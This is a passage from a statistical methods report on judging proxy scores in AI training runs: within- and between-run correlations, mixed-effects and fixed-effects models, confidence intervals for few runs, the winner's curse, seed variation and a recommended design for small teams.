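| E | (4, 7), (5, 9), (6, 7), (7, 6), (8, 6) | (6, 7) | −.5 |
| F | (6, 14), (7, 12), (8, 12), (9, 9), (10, 8) | (8, 11) | −1.5 |
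| G | (8, 11), (9, 13), (10, 11), (11, 12), (12, 13) | (10, 12) | +.3 |

The same sums as before give these estimates:

| Level | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Within runs | −.70 | −.64 |
| Between runs | 1.10 | .96 |
| Pooled | .59 | .52 |

Random slopes mainly change the standard error of β_W. A model with one common slope treats the differences between the runs' slopes as extra scatter among 20 checkpoints. It gives a standard error of .22 and a 95% interval from −1.16 to −.24, which seems to show that the proxy is harmful within runs. But the question is usually about runs in general, and there are only four. Their slopes have a standard deviation of .78, so the average slope has a standard error of .78/√4 = .39 and, with so few runs, a 95% interval from −1.95 to +.55. For balanced data like these, a mixed-effects model with random slopes gives the same average and standard error.

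The mixed-effects model also separates real variation in slope between runs from chance variation. The variance of the four slopes is .61, and scatter around the lines would produce about .08 of that. The remaining .53 corresponds to a standard deviation of .73. If slopes are normally distributed with an average of −.70, about one new run in six would have a positive slope. Four runs are too few to make that estimate reliable, but a team with forty could use the same calculation to judge how far to trust the average slope in its next run.

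The model also adjusts its estimate for each run. Run G is probably unusual partly by chance, so the model moves G's slope closer to the average, from .30 to .16. This adjustment, called *shrinkage*, is strongest for runs with few or noisy checkpoints.

Allowing slopes to vary can change a conclusion. Milner and Kubota reported in 2005 that democracy leads countries to open their economies to trade. In a reanalysis with random slopes, the average effect within countries disappeared; it had been due to a single country, Bangladesh. Another reanalysis examined Reinhart and Rogoff's 2010 claim that public debt slows economic growth, and found that the coefficient hardly changed but its standard error tripled.

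### Repeated-measures correlation

If you want only a within-run correlation, you don't need a mixed-effects model. The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman described a simpler method in 1995, which Bakdash and Marusich call *repeated-measures correlation* and have made available as a package for the statistics program R. It fits a line to each run, with a separate intercept for each but the same slope for all. The coefficient is

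r_rm = ±√[SS_proxy / (SS_proxy + SS_error)]

SS_proxy is the sum of squares for the within-run variation in the true score that the common slope explains, and SS_error is the sum of squares for the rest. The correlation has the same sign as the slope. It equals the correlation of the centred scores, so it is the r_within in the identity for the pooled correlation. Its significance test has N(k−1) − 1 degrees of freedom, where N is the number of runs and k is the number of checkpoints in each run.

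For runs D to G, SS_proxy is 19.6 and SS_error is 28.4, so r_rm is −.64 with 15 degrees of freedom.

Bakdash and Marusich argue that the method tests for a common slope rather than assuming one, because unequal slopes increase the error and bring the coefficient closer to zero. This is true, but scatter around each run's own line has the same effect, and the coefficient doesn't separate the two. In runs D to G, unequal slopes account for 18.4 of the 28.4 units of error, and scatter for the other 10.0. With parallel lines and the same scatter, the coefficient would have been −.81. Four parallel runs with noisier scores could also produce −.64, but the proxy would then be misleading in all four, whereas here it works in run G. The 15 degrees of freedom are also based on the number of checkpoints, so the significance test has the same problem as the narrow interval above. Bakdash and Marusich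 recommend a multilevel (mixed-effects) model when differences in slope are important.

Their second example shows the coefficient reversing. Eleven people searched for targets on a screen in four blocks of 288 trials, and the team correlated each person's average reaction time and accuracy in each block:

| Level | Correlation of reaction time and accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Within people | −.41 | −.66 to −.07 |
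| Between people's averages | .59 | −.01 to .88 |
| Pooled | .38 | .09 to .61 |

Bakdash and Marusich interpret the negative within-person correlation as a trade-off in which people make more mistakes when they hurry. But their published code uses reaction time, so a correlation of −.41 means that people were less accurate in their slower blocks, which is the opposite of a trade-off. Practice could explain this if people became faster and more accurate from one block to the next. The within-person and between-person correlations do have opposite signs, but the between-person correlation is not quite significant and the within-person correlation may come from a time trend.

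### A model with two outcomes

The regression above treats each run's average proxy score as exact. If a run has only a few noisy checkpoints, its average is noisy too, and Sanders and Konold warn that this can distort the between-group slope. A model with two outcomes can correct for the noise and estimate both correlations at once:

x_ij = μ_x + a_i + c_ij

y_ij = μ_y + b_i + d_ij

Here μ_x and μ_y are the overall averages, a_i and b_i are the run's lasting deviations from them, and c_ij and d_ij are the checkpoint's deviations from its run's level. The correlation of a and b is the between-run correlation, and the correlation of c and d is the within-run correlation. In most programs, you fit this model by giving each checkpoint two rows, one for the proxy score and one for the true score, with a column to label them.

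The correction can be large because noise in the averages carries the within-run relation into the between-run estimate:

covariance of run averages = covariance of a and b + (covariance of c and d)/m

Noise in run averages has the same form as the noise problem in online experiments, with checkpoints in place of users. Suppose the runs' lasting levels have a variance of 1 on both scores and a correlation of .8, while the checkpoint deviations have a variance of 4 on both scores and a correlation of −.5. With four checkpoints per run, the averages have a variance of 1 + 4/4 = 2 and a covariance of .8 − 2/4 = .3, so their correlation is .15. With 40 checkpoints, it is .68. The two-outcome model estimates the correlation between the lasting levels, which is .8 in both cases.

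*Correlation Coefficients for a Study with Repeated Measures* compares correlations from models of this general kind with the simple correlation of averages. According to the paper, the simple correlation should do well when repeated values of the same measure are strongly correlated, because the averages then contain little noise.

The correction can also give an impossible result. Applied to runs D to G by subtraction, it gives a between-run correlation of 1.09. A program that keeps the estimate within bounds would report a correlation of 1 or fail to reach an answer. Four runs are too few for this model, but the model also assumes that checkpoints fluctuate at random around their run's level, whereas the proxy score in runs D to G rises by one point at every checkpoint. Because that rise is the same in all four runs, it adds no noise to their average proxy scores, but the model corrects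 for it as if it did. Adding the training step to both equations avoids this, because c and d then measure deviations from the trend. However, the within-run correlation then also excludes the trend, which may be the part that the team wants to know about.

### Training time as a third variable

There are two simple ways to remove a shared time trend from a within-run correlation. One is to correlate the changes between successive checkpoints, as in this made-up run:

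| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| True score | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The two scores correlate at .79. But from one checkpoint to the next, the proxy changes by 2, 0, 2 and 0, while the true score changes by 0, 2, 0 and 2, so the changes correlate at −1. The other method is to add the training step to the regression as a predictor. This compares each checkpoint with its predicted value on the trend, and here it also gives a correlation of −1.

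Correlating the changes between checkpoints removes the run's level and reduces a steady trend to a constant, and the analyst does not have to decide what shape the trend has across runs. However, the changes are noisy, because each contains the measurement error of two checkpoints, and over a short interval there may be little real change to detect. Longer gaps between checkpoints help with this. If both scores come from the same test answers, their errors can also be correlated, because a lucky set of answers raises both scores at one checkpoint and both then drop at the next. Using separate answers for the two scores avoids this problem.

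Adding the step to the model can remove the effect that the team is looking for, because in an over-optimised run that effect appears as a change over steps. In runs A to G, the proxy rises by exactly one point per checkpoint, so within a run the proxy and the step rise together exactly and no regression can separate their effects. Where a regression can separate them, the adjusted slope shows only whether a checkpoint with an unusually high proxy score for its stage also has an unusually high true score.

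The unadjusted correlation is still the right one for choosing among saved checkpoints, while the adjusted one helps to show whether the proxy contains information beyond elapsed training time. To learn whether further optimisation will raise the true score, a team would look at how both scores moved over the latest part of the run, though that trend may reverse.

Some analysts give every training step its own intercept, as well as every run. Kropko and Kubinec (2017), in *Why the Two-Way Fixed Effects Model Is Difficult to Interpret*, show that the resulting slope is a complicated mixture of variation over time and variation between units. For optimisation runs, the model compares how far each run is above or below its own average at a given step with how far the other runs are above or below theirs. This mixes fluctuations within a run with differences in how quickly runs improve. A separate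 trend line for each run is easier to interpret, because the remaining slope reflects only fluctuations around each run's own trend.

### Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other

After an analyst has removed the trend, the errors of neighbouring checkpoints usually still resemble each other, because the model changes only a little between them. Statisticians call this *autocorrelation*. It usually leaves the slope roughly right but makes its standard error too small. For two unrelated series in which each value correlates with the next at φ_x and φ_y, m checkpoints carry about as much information about the correlation as

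m·(1 − φ_x·φ_y)/(1 + φ_x·φ_y)

independent ones. If both values are .9, then 200 checkpoints are worth about 21.

Many mixed-effects programs can model each error as a fraction of the previous one plus new noise. This works best when checkpoints are evenly spaced and the fraction is similar in all runs. If the previous checkpoint's true score is included as a predictor instead, run-mean centring biases its coefficient downwards in short runs, because the subtracted mean includes the scores being predicted.

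A more robust method is to calculate one slope for each run and obtain the standard error only from the variation among those slopes, as in the hand calculation for runs D to G. This works however strongly the checkpoints within a run resemble each other, as long as the runs are independent. The *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, should likewise resample whole runs. The R package for repeated-measures correlation resamples individual observations within each person, which for training runs would break up the sequence of checkpoints and treat them as independent.

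### True scores that peak

If the true score rises and then falls along a run, a single slope is wrong for both parts. In the earlier example with checkpoints at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 2) and (5, 1), the slope is zero. Bakdash and Marusich suggest transforming the scores when a relation is curved, but a transformation that preserves the order of the scores can straighten only a curve that always rises or always falls. They also suggest a nonlinear mixed-effects model, which can fit a peak.

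The simplest such model uses two straight lines that meet at a *knot*, k:

y_ij = intercept of run i + β_1·x_ij + β_2·max(0, x_ij − k) + e_ij

The last slope term is zero up to the knot and grows after it, so the slope is β_1 before the knot and β_1 + β_2 after it. With k = 3, β_1 = 1 and β_2 = −2 fit the five checkpoints exactly, giving slopes of +1 and −1. A *spline* is a curve made from several such pieces and suits runs whose slope changes gradually. A stage term works similarly, giving early, middle and late checkpoints separate slopes.

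Choosing the knot is the difficult part. Putting it where the true score was highest makes noise look like a reversal, because even a true score that only fluctuates at random around a constant level will tend to rise towards its highest value and fall after it. The analyst can fix the knot before looking at the true scores, take it from other runs, or check whether the bent line predicts whole runs left out of the fit.

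Runs may also peak at different steps. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, one policy peaked around step 130 and another around step 320. A shared knot at step 225 would put some of the first policy's decline in the rising part and some of the second policy's rise in the falling part, so both estimated slopes would be too close to zero. It helps to measure the stage of a run by something that predicts the peak better than the step does, such as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, or to let the knot differ between runs if there are enough checkpoints.

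### Fixed effects or random effects

A *fixed-effects* model estimates a separate intercept for each run, without assuming that the intercepts come from a common distribution. This has the same effect on the slope as centring both scores. For runs D to G, the model gives a within-run slope of −.70.

Many economists and political scientists prefer the fixed-effects model because it removes every lasting difference between runs, measured or not. They object that a random-effects model assumes the random intercepts are unrelated to the predictor. This assumption is often false in optimisation because starting models differ, and the slope on the uncentred proxy score then mixes the within-run and between-run slopes.

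Defenders of random effects reply that the objection applies only to a model that leaves out the run averages. Once the run average x̄_i is in the model, a random-intercept model gives the same within-run slope as fixed effects, as Mundlak showed in 1978. It also gives the between-run slope, which a fixed-effects model can't estimate because the separate intercepts absorb every difference between runs. *The fixed versus random effects debate and how it relates to centering* (Hamaker and Muthén, 2020) shows that economists arguing about fixed and random effects and psychologists arguing about how to centre a predictor face the same problem.

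This also changes how to interpret the *Hausman test*, which many researchers use to choose between fixed and random effects. The test compares the two models' slopes and rejects random effects if they differ significantly. But the slopes differ when the within-run and between-run relations differ. Here that difference is the result of interest, and Mundlak's form tests for it directly. A researcher who responded by switching to fixed effects would lose the between-run slope, even though the test had shown that it differs from the within-run slope.

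The reply is convincing for the within-run slope, β_W, but not for the between-run slope, β_B. Differences in starting model still affect β_B in either form, so it is still useful only for choosing among finished runs.

Fixed effects need no assumption about how run intercepts are distributed, and they work with three or four runs, whereas random effects typically need at least five groups, according to Bakdash and Marusich. An analyst can also use fixed effects to give each run its own slope or time trend. Random effects are more useful when there are many runs with few checkpoints each, because the estimates for noisy runs draw on data from the other runs. An analyst can also use them to test whether a property of the run, such as the size of its starting model, explains why its slope is unusual. McNeish and Kelley (2019) describe ways to combine features of both models. If the true score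 is pass or fail for each test item rather than an average, the equivalence between fixed and random effects is only approximate, though the difference is usually small.

The choice of groups sometimes matters more than the choice between fixed and random effects. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, which compares people with models, the main coefficient is −.655 with fixed effects for puzzles and −.660 with random intercepts for puzzles. Adding a random intercept for each person or model changes it to −.940. Similarly, a team whose runs share starting models can group checkpoints by run alone or also group runs by starting model.

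The two approaches can also give different average slopes when runs cover different ranges of the proxy. A fixed-effects model with one common slope gives more weight to runs whose proxy scores vary more. In the earlier example of two runs with slopes of −1 and +1, the common slope is −.80 because the proxy varied three times as widely in the first run, which gives that run nine times the weight. A model with random slopes weights the two runs about equally when the scores have little noise, so its average slope is near zero. That average is the better forecast for a new run, because the common slope mainly describes the run with the widest range of proxy scores.

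## Number of runs, choice of checkpoints and the selection of winners

A between-run correlation has one data point per run, however many checkpoints the team saves. Few teams can afford many full training runs, so this correlation is usually harder to estimate precisely than the within-run correlation.

### How much a few runs can tell

The statistician R. A. Fisher devised the usual confidence interval for a correlation. You first convert the correlation r to

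z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

For n independent runs with roughly normal scores, Fisher's z has a standard error of about 1/√(n−3). Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting both results back to correlations, gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

Suppose four runs have a between-run correlation of .97. Then z is 2.09 and its standard error is 1, so the interval for z runs from .13 to 4.05, and the interval for the correlation from .13 to .999. The proxy could be almost perfect or nearly useless for ranking runs. Ten runs with a correlation of .80 tell us more, although the correlation is lower:

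| Number of runs | 95% interval for a correlation of .50 | 95% interval for a correlation of .80 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −.89 to .99 | −.70 to .996 |
| 5 | −.68 to .96 | −.28 to .99 |
| 10 | −.19 to .86 | .34 to .95 |
| 20 | .07 to .77 | .55 to .92 |
| 40 | .22 to .70 | .65 to .89 |

With three runs the standard error is infinite, so the method gives no interval at all. Many papers train exactly three seeds.

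### Why more checkpoints don't replace runs

Checkpoints of the same run resemble one another, so another checkpoint adds less information than a new run would. When estimating an average, statisticians measure this with the *design effect*, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives as 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same group. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

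*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each of 30 units, and a ρ of .60. The design effect is 12.4, so the 600 segments carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Recording more segments from the same units would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 30/.60 = 50. The paper recommends using the number of groups as the main guide to sample size, since ρ is rarely known precisely.

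For a correlation between two unrelated scores, the design effect is roughly 1 + (m−1)·ρx·ρy, with one ρ for each score. Suppose a team saves 50 checkpoints from each of four runs and finds a pooled correlation of .30. If it treats the 200 checkpoints as independent, the p-value is about .00002. But if 90% of each score's variance lies between runs, the design effect is about 41 and the effective sample size is about 5. With five independent points, a correlation of .30 has a p-value of about .6.

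The same mistake occurs when an analyst counts test questions instead of checkpoints. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) compares reinforcement learning methods for models that read images. Pooling 21,342 question records gives p = .00027 for an improvement, but each method has only two training seeds. The paper acknowledges that two seeds can only indicate how much results vary. The small p-value is good evidence that these trained models differ, but weak evidence that the method would win again with new seeds.

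### Resampling whole runs

If you bootstrap by resampling whole runs, you don't need to calculate the design effect. From ten runs, you draw ten with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and you keep every checkpoint of each run you draw. You compute both correlations on this new data set and repeat the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each correlation is its 95% confidence interval. The bootstrap is especially useful for the difference between the two correlations, because they come from the same runs and there is no simple formula for the interval.

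If resampling draws a run twice, each copy needs its own label, or the software will merge them into one run. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026) explains this for patients. It's also better not to resample the checkpoints within each run. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) points out that resampling within a group can include the same observation twice, which makes the group's members look more alike than they are.

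*The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) compares resampling rows with resampling whole questions, using 25,028 rows from only 500 questions. For one estimate, resampling rows gave an interval from .888 to .894, while resampling whole questions gave one from .876 to .905, almost five times as wide. Shuffling the rows among the questions removed the difference in width, so it must come from the resemblance between rows of the same question.

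The bootstrap can't make up for a lack of runs, though. With four runs, a third of the resamples contain only two different ones. Two points always lie on a line, so the correlation is then exactly +1 or −1. For runs D to G in the previous section, whose averages correlate at .965, no resample gives a correlation below .92, so the bootstrap interval is .92 to 1. Fisher's is .05 to .999. With so few runs, Fisher's interval is safer to report.

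### Which checkpoint stands for the run

The between-run correlation also depends on the score that represents each run. Here are four made-up runs, with the proxy score first and the true score second:

| Run | Early | Middle | Late | Run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | (2, 2) | (3, 4) | (4, 6) | (3, 4) |
| J | (3, 5) | (8, 3) | (4, 7) | (5, 5) |
| K | (5, 6) | (6, 7) | (7, 8) | (6, 7) |
| L | (6, 7) | (7, 8) | (8, 6) | (7, 7) |

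Across runs, proxy and true scores correlate at .94 when each run is represented by its average, .13 when it is represented by its last checkpoint, and −.28 when it is represented by the checkpoint with the best proxy score. Run J causes much of the difference. Its proxy score jumped at the middle checkpoint while its true score fell, and later training undid both changes. Averaging the run partly hides the middle checkpoint and using the last checkpoint leaves it out, but choosing the best proxy score selects it.

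A team should use the summary that matches what it will do with the runs. If it releases the last checkpoint of a run, it should use the correlation among last checkpoints. If it releases the checkpoint with the best proxy score, it needs the correlation among those checkpoints, even though that is the lowest of the three here. The run average contains the least noise, but it doesn't describe any single checkpoint that a team would release.

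*DyJR* (2026) compares reinforcement learning methods using the checkpoint from each run with the highest average score on six benchmarks. In every run this was the last checkpoint, at step 240, so always reporting the last one would have given the same results. The paper notes that choosing checkpoints by benchmark score can, in general, make results look too good.

### The best of several noisy scores

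This bias is called the *winner's curse*. A simple simulation reproduces it. Give every candidate a real proxy score of 50, add random noise with a standard deviation of 5, and record the highest score. Then score the winner again with fresh noise. The second column of the table shows the average that the winning score approaches over many repetitions, and the fresh score always averages 50. The last two columns are for candidates whose real scores also differ, with a standard deviation of 5:

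| Candidates | Winning score, equal candidates | Winning score, unequal candidates | Winner's fresh score, unequal candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 57.3 | 53.6 |
| 16 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 67.7 | 58.9 |

When the candidates differ, choosing the highest score does find a better one, but only half of its lead is real. In general the real share is

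real variance / (real variance + noise variance)

which is 25/(25 + 25) here. None of this requires a flawed proxy. The fresh score is still a proxy score, and the true score may fall short of it for all the other reasons in this report.

The winner's curse can also distort a between-run correlation. If each run is represented by its best proxy score, a run with 16 saved checkpoints will score 3.7 points higher on average than an equally good run with 4. Runs therefore need either the same number of checkpoints or a fresh proxy score for the chosen checkpoint.

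Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the winner's curse in language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. A loop keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small selection set, and they measured held-out accuracy on a separate set of 600 items. The final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than the held-out accuracy with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. They also tested GEPA, a published program for improving prompts, from a starting prompt that was already good. With 16 items, it appeared to gain 25.0 points on each of two tasks, but the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

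They removed the average bias by scoring the first and last versions on 64 items that the loop never used for selection. This took about a tenth of the resources of a loop with 16 selection items. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, as much as a typical gain. If no fresh items are left, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction that gives valid intervals for the winner from the original scores.

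### Why correlations shrink among the leaders

A team that can measure the true score of only a few runs will be tempted to pick those with the highest proxy scores. This selection lowers the correlation between proxy and true scores, even if the proxy works equally well at every level. The effect is called *range restriction*, and it occurs because the selected runs have similar proxy scores, while their true scores scatter as widely around the regression line as those of the other runs.

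Let u be the standard deviation of the proxy score among the selected runs, divided by its standard deviation among all runs. If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, then

r among selected runs = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

For normally distributed scores, a correlation of .80 among all runs falls to .63 in the top half and .55 in the top quarter. It keeps falling as selection gets stricter, as it did for published models.

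A weak correlation among the leaders, such as the one in the upper half of Anthropic's search results, is therefore not enough to show that the proxy stops working there. The slope is a better test because, if the relation is a straight line, selecting runs by their proxy score leaves its slope unchanged on average. A clearly flatter slope among the leaders suggests that the relation bends. Solving the formula for r also gives an estimate of the correlation among all runs, but the formula assumes a straight line, and over-optimisation breaks that assumption.

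### What one success is worth

Teams often support a proxy by showing that the winner of one run also did well on the true score. This is a single data point, so it has no variation from which to compute a correlation. Comparing the winner with the starting model gives two points, but their correlation is +1 or −1 regardless of how good the proxy is.

As with Anthropic's searches, we learn little about the proxy from a winner that beats the starting model if most candidates beat it too. If 90% of candidates beat it, there is about a one-in-three chance that the winners of ten separate searches would all do so, even if the proxy were unrelated to the true score.

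A clear trend across several models trained with the same seed can be misleading. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) fine-tuned a model on four amounts of data, all with seed 42, and its error score improved steadily from .049 to .035. One of the steps was statistically significant, but the significance test accounted for the choice of test items and not for the choice of seed. With three new seeds, the improvement disappeared, and the average scores for the four amounts were .0397, .0403, .0407 and .0407.

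### How noise weakens both correlations

Measurement noise pulls a correlation toward zero. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance that is real, the same ratio as in the winner's curse. If the noise in the two scores is unrelated, then

observed correlation = real correlation × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of true score)

Measurement error lowers the observed correlation between two scores, an effect called *attenuation*. With reliabilities of .5 and .8, a real correlation of .90 shows up as .57. The formula for attenuation doesn't hold if both scores come from the same test answers.

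Suppose the true score is a success rate near 50%, and the runs' real success rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. Testing each run with 100 independent attempts adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the reliability is 9/(9 + 25), or .26. A noiseless proxy with a real correlation of .90 with the true score would appear to correlate at .46. With 1,000 attempts per run, it would appear to correlate at .80.

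A team choosing which finished run to release should treat differences between seeds as real, because it will release one particular run. If it is choosing a recipe instead, it should treat those differences as noise, because the next run will have a new seed.

Test noise can be large. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports that a model averaged 54.2% over four rounds of testing on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points and no retraining between rounds. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on reinforcement learning with a small budget, describes a checkpoint that answered 66.7% of about 36 trivia questions correctly, but scored 55.6% on a set of 500.

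### Checkpoint noise and differences between models

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) asked which benchmarks can reliably rank language models during pretraining. They defined a benchmark's *signal* as the largest difference between any two models' final scores, divided by the average score. Its *noise* is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by that model's average. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the scores of a one-billion-parameter model's last 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 percentage points.

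The team then checked whether small models trained on 25 different collections of text ranked the collections in the same order as larger models. The ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how well the rankings agreed, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the ratio was only 1.2, so the scores of the best and worst of the 25 models differed by little more than one model's normal fluctuations. The small models ranked 46% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

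Averaging each model's last few checkpoints raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of all 30 benchmarks. Measuring how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, instead of whether it gets the answer right, raised the ratio on GSM8K from 1.2 to 7.0 and the share of correctly ranked pairs from 46% to 77%. But probability is a different measure from accuracy, so a team that cares about right answers would be introducing another proxy.

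Heineman and colleagues also trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also had scores that varied more between these runs, with an R² of .82 for initial weights and .86 for data order. The team therefore uses checkpoint noise as a substitute for seed noise, which takes more compute to measure.

Verma argues that checkpoint noise can't be used to decide how many seeds an experiment needs. This is compatible with the R² of .82 across benchmarks, which means that checkpoint noise can identify the benchmarks on which seeds will vary most. The standard deviation between checkpoints can still differ from the one between runs, and a confidence interval for runs needs the latter. The evidence also comes from the end of pretraining, when scores change slowly. In reinforcement learning, scores may still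 be rising or falling at the last checkpoints, and the standard deviation between checkpoints then includes that trend.

### Seed variation in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a source of randomness that ordinary fine-tuning lacks. As *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) explains, the model learns from its own sampled answers, so different seeds can produce different answers and rewards from the same data. Recent measurements of the resulting variation differ by a factor of ten or more.

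At the low end, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of about .5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter model that writes code, and .7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), the average over six maths benchmarks varied by .4 to .6 points. At the high end, Verma reports a standard deviation of about 5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point difference between two recipes takes about 16 seeds per recipe, and detecting a 2-point difference takes nearly 100.

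Averages over several benchmarks hide some of the variation between seeds. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three seeds of the same method averaged between 49.5% and 50.2% over six benchmarks, but ranged from 24.2% to 26.5% on AIME24. The variation also depends on the starting model. *PRIOR* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to two differently fine-tuned versions of a model, and the standard deviation was 0.19 points for one and 1.08 for the other.

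For measures other than accuracy, the conclusion can depend on the seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much a model's actions depend on its stated reasoning, and three runs with the same reward but different seeds gave .046, −.070 and .110. Results can also be similar across seeds. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), at each learning rate that caused a collapse, the runs for all three seeds collapsed in the same batch of training.

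Most of these figures come from three seeds, which is far too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of .5 from three seeds is compatible with a true value anywhere from .26 to 3.1. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots, found that on two tasks the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three happened to give similar results.

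Small variation between seeds makes recipes easier to compare, but it also makes a between-run correlation over seeds harder to measure. For a success rate near 50%, a reliability of .8 requires about 10,000/s² independent attempts per run, where s is the real standard deviation between runs in percentage points. That is 400 attempts if s is 5, and 40,000 if s is .5. In the second case the seeds are so similar that choosing between them hardly matters, and the effort is better used on runs that differ more.

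### A design for a small team

Ten runs are a reasonable minimum. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) also suggests ten seeds as a practical minimum. If the real between-run correlation is .80, ten runs have about an 80% chance of giving an interval that excludes zero. If it is .50, the team would need 29 runs for the same chance. Ten runs would also give a more precise estimate of the average within-run slope. If the slopes vary as much as in runs D to G, the margin of error for that average falls from 1.25 with four runs to about .56 with ten.

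The runs should differ in the way that the team's future choices will. The team can test whether the proxy can pick the best seed by training ten seeds of one recipe. For testing whether it can rank recipes, ten recipes with one seed each are more informative than three recipes with three seeds each, because the latter include only three independent recipes. Smaller models make ten runs more practical, though the result may not carry over to larger ones. For agents that learn from a series of tasks, the order of the tasks should vary as well. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that in one case, shuffling the tasks turned an expected gain of 1.5% into a loss of 4.5%.

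The team trains every run to its full planned length and scores six checkpoints from each on the true measure: the starting model and the checkpoints at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of training. Because these steps are fixed, proxy scores don't affect which checkpoints enter the within-run correlation. If the checkpoint with the best proxy score is not among the six, the team scores it too but leaves it out of that correlation. In an automated search, the team instead draws two candidates at random from each third of the run and adds the winner.

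This makes at most 70 checkpoints, or 35,000 graded answers at 500 each. If people have to grade them, the team can save money by grading fewer answers from the intermediate checkpoints. Noise in the true score makes a within-run slope less precise but doesn't bias it, whereas noise in the proxy biases it toward zero. So 100 graded answers may be enough for each intermediate checkpoint, as long as the proxy score comes from many more. Each run's last checkpoint and the one with its best proxy score should keep all 500, because they determine the between-run correlation. With at most 20 such checkpoints, the total falls to about 15,000 graded answers. Every run should use the same test items, so that none gets an easier test.

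Before looking at any true scores, the team writes down:

- the decision that the proxy will guide, and which correlation that decision needs
- the score that will represent each run, such as its last checkpoint
- where the early part of a run ends and the late part begins
- how it will treat runs that crash or collapse, which should normally stay in the analysis
- which proxy items it will use to choose the best checkpoint, and which separate ones to score it again

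The report should give the number of runs next to every correlation. It should include the between-run correlation with its Fisher interval, the within-run slope of each run for the early and late parts, and the standard deviation of both scores within and between runs. A table with the run, step, proxy score and true score of every checkpoint takes little space and lets other people try a different summary. A team with only three or four runs can still report the slope within each one, but it should compare the runs on a plot and leave out the correlation coefficient.
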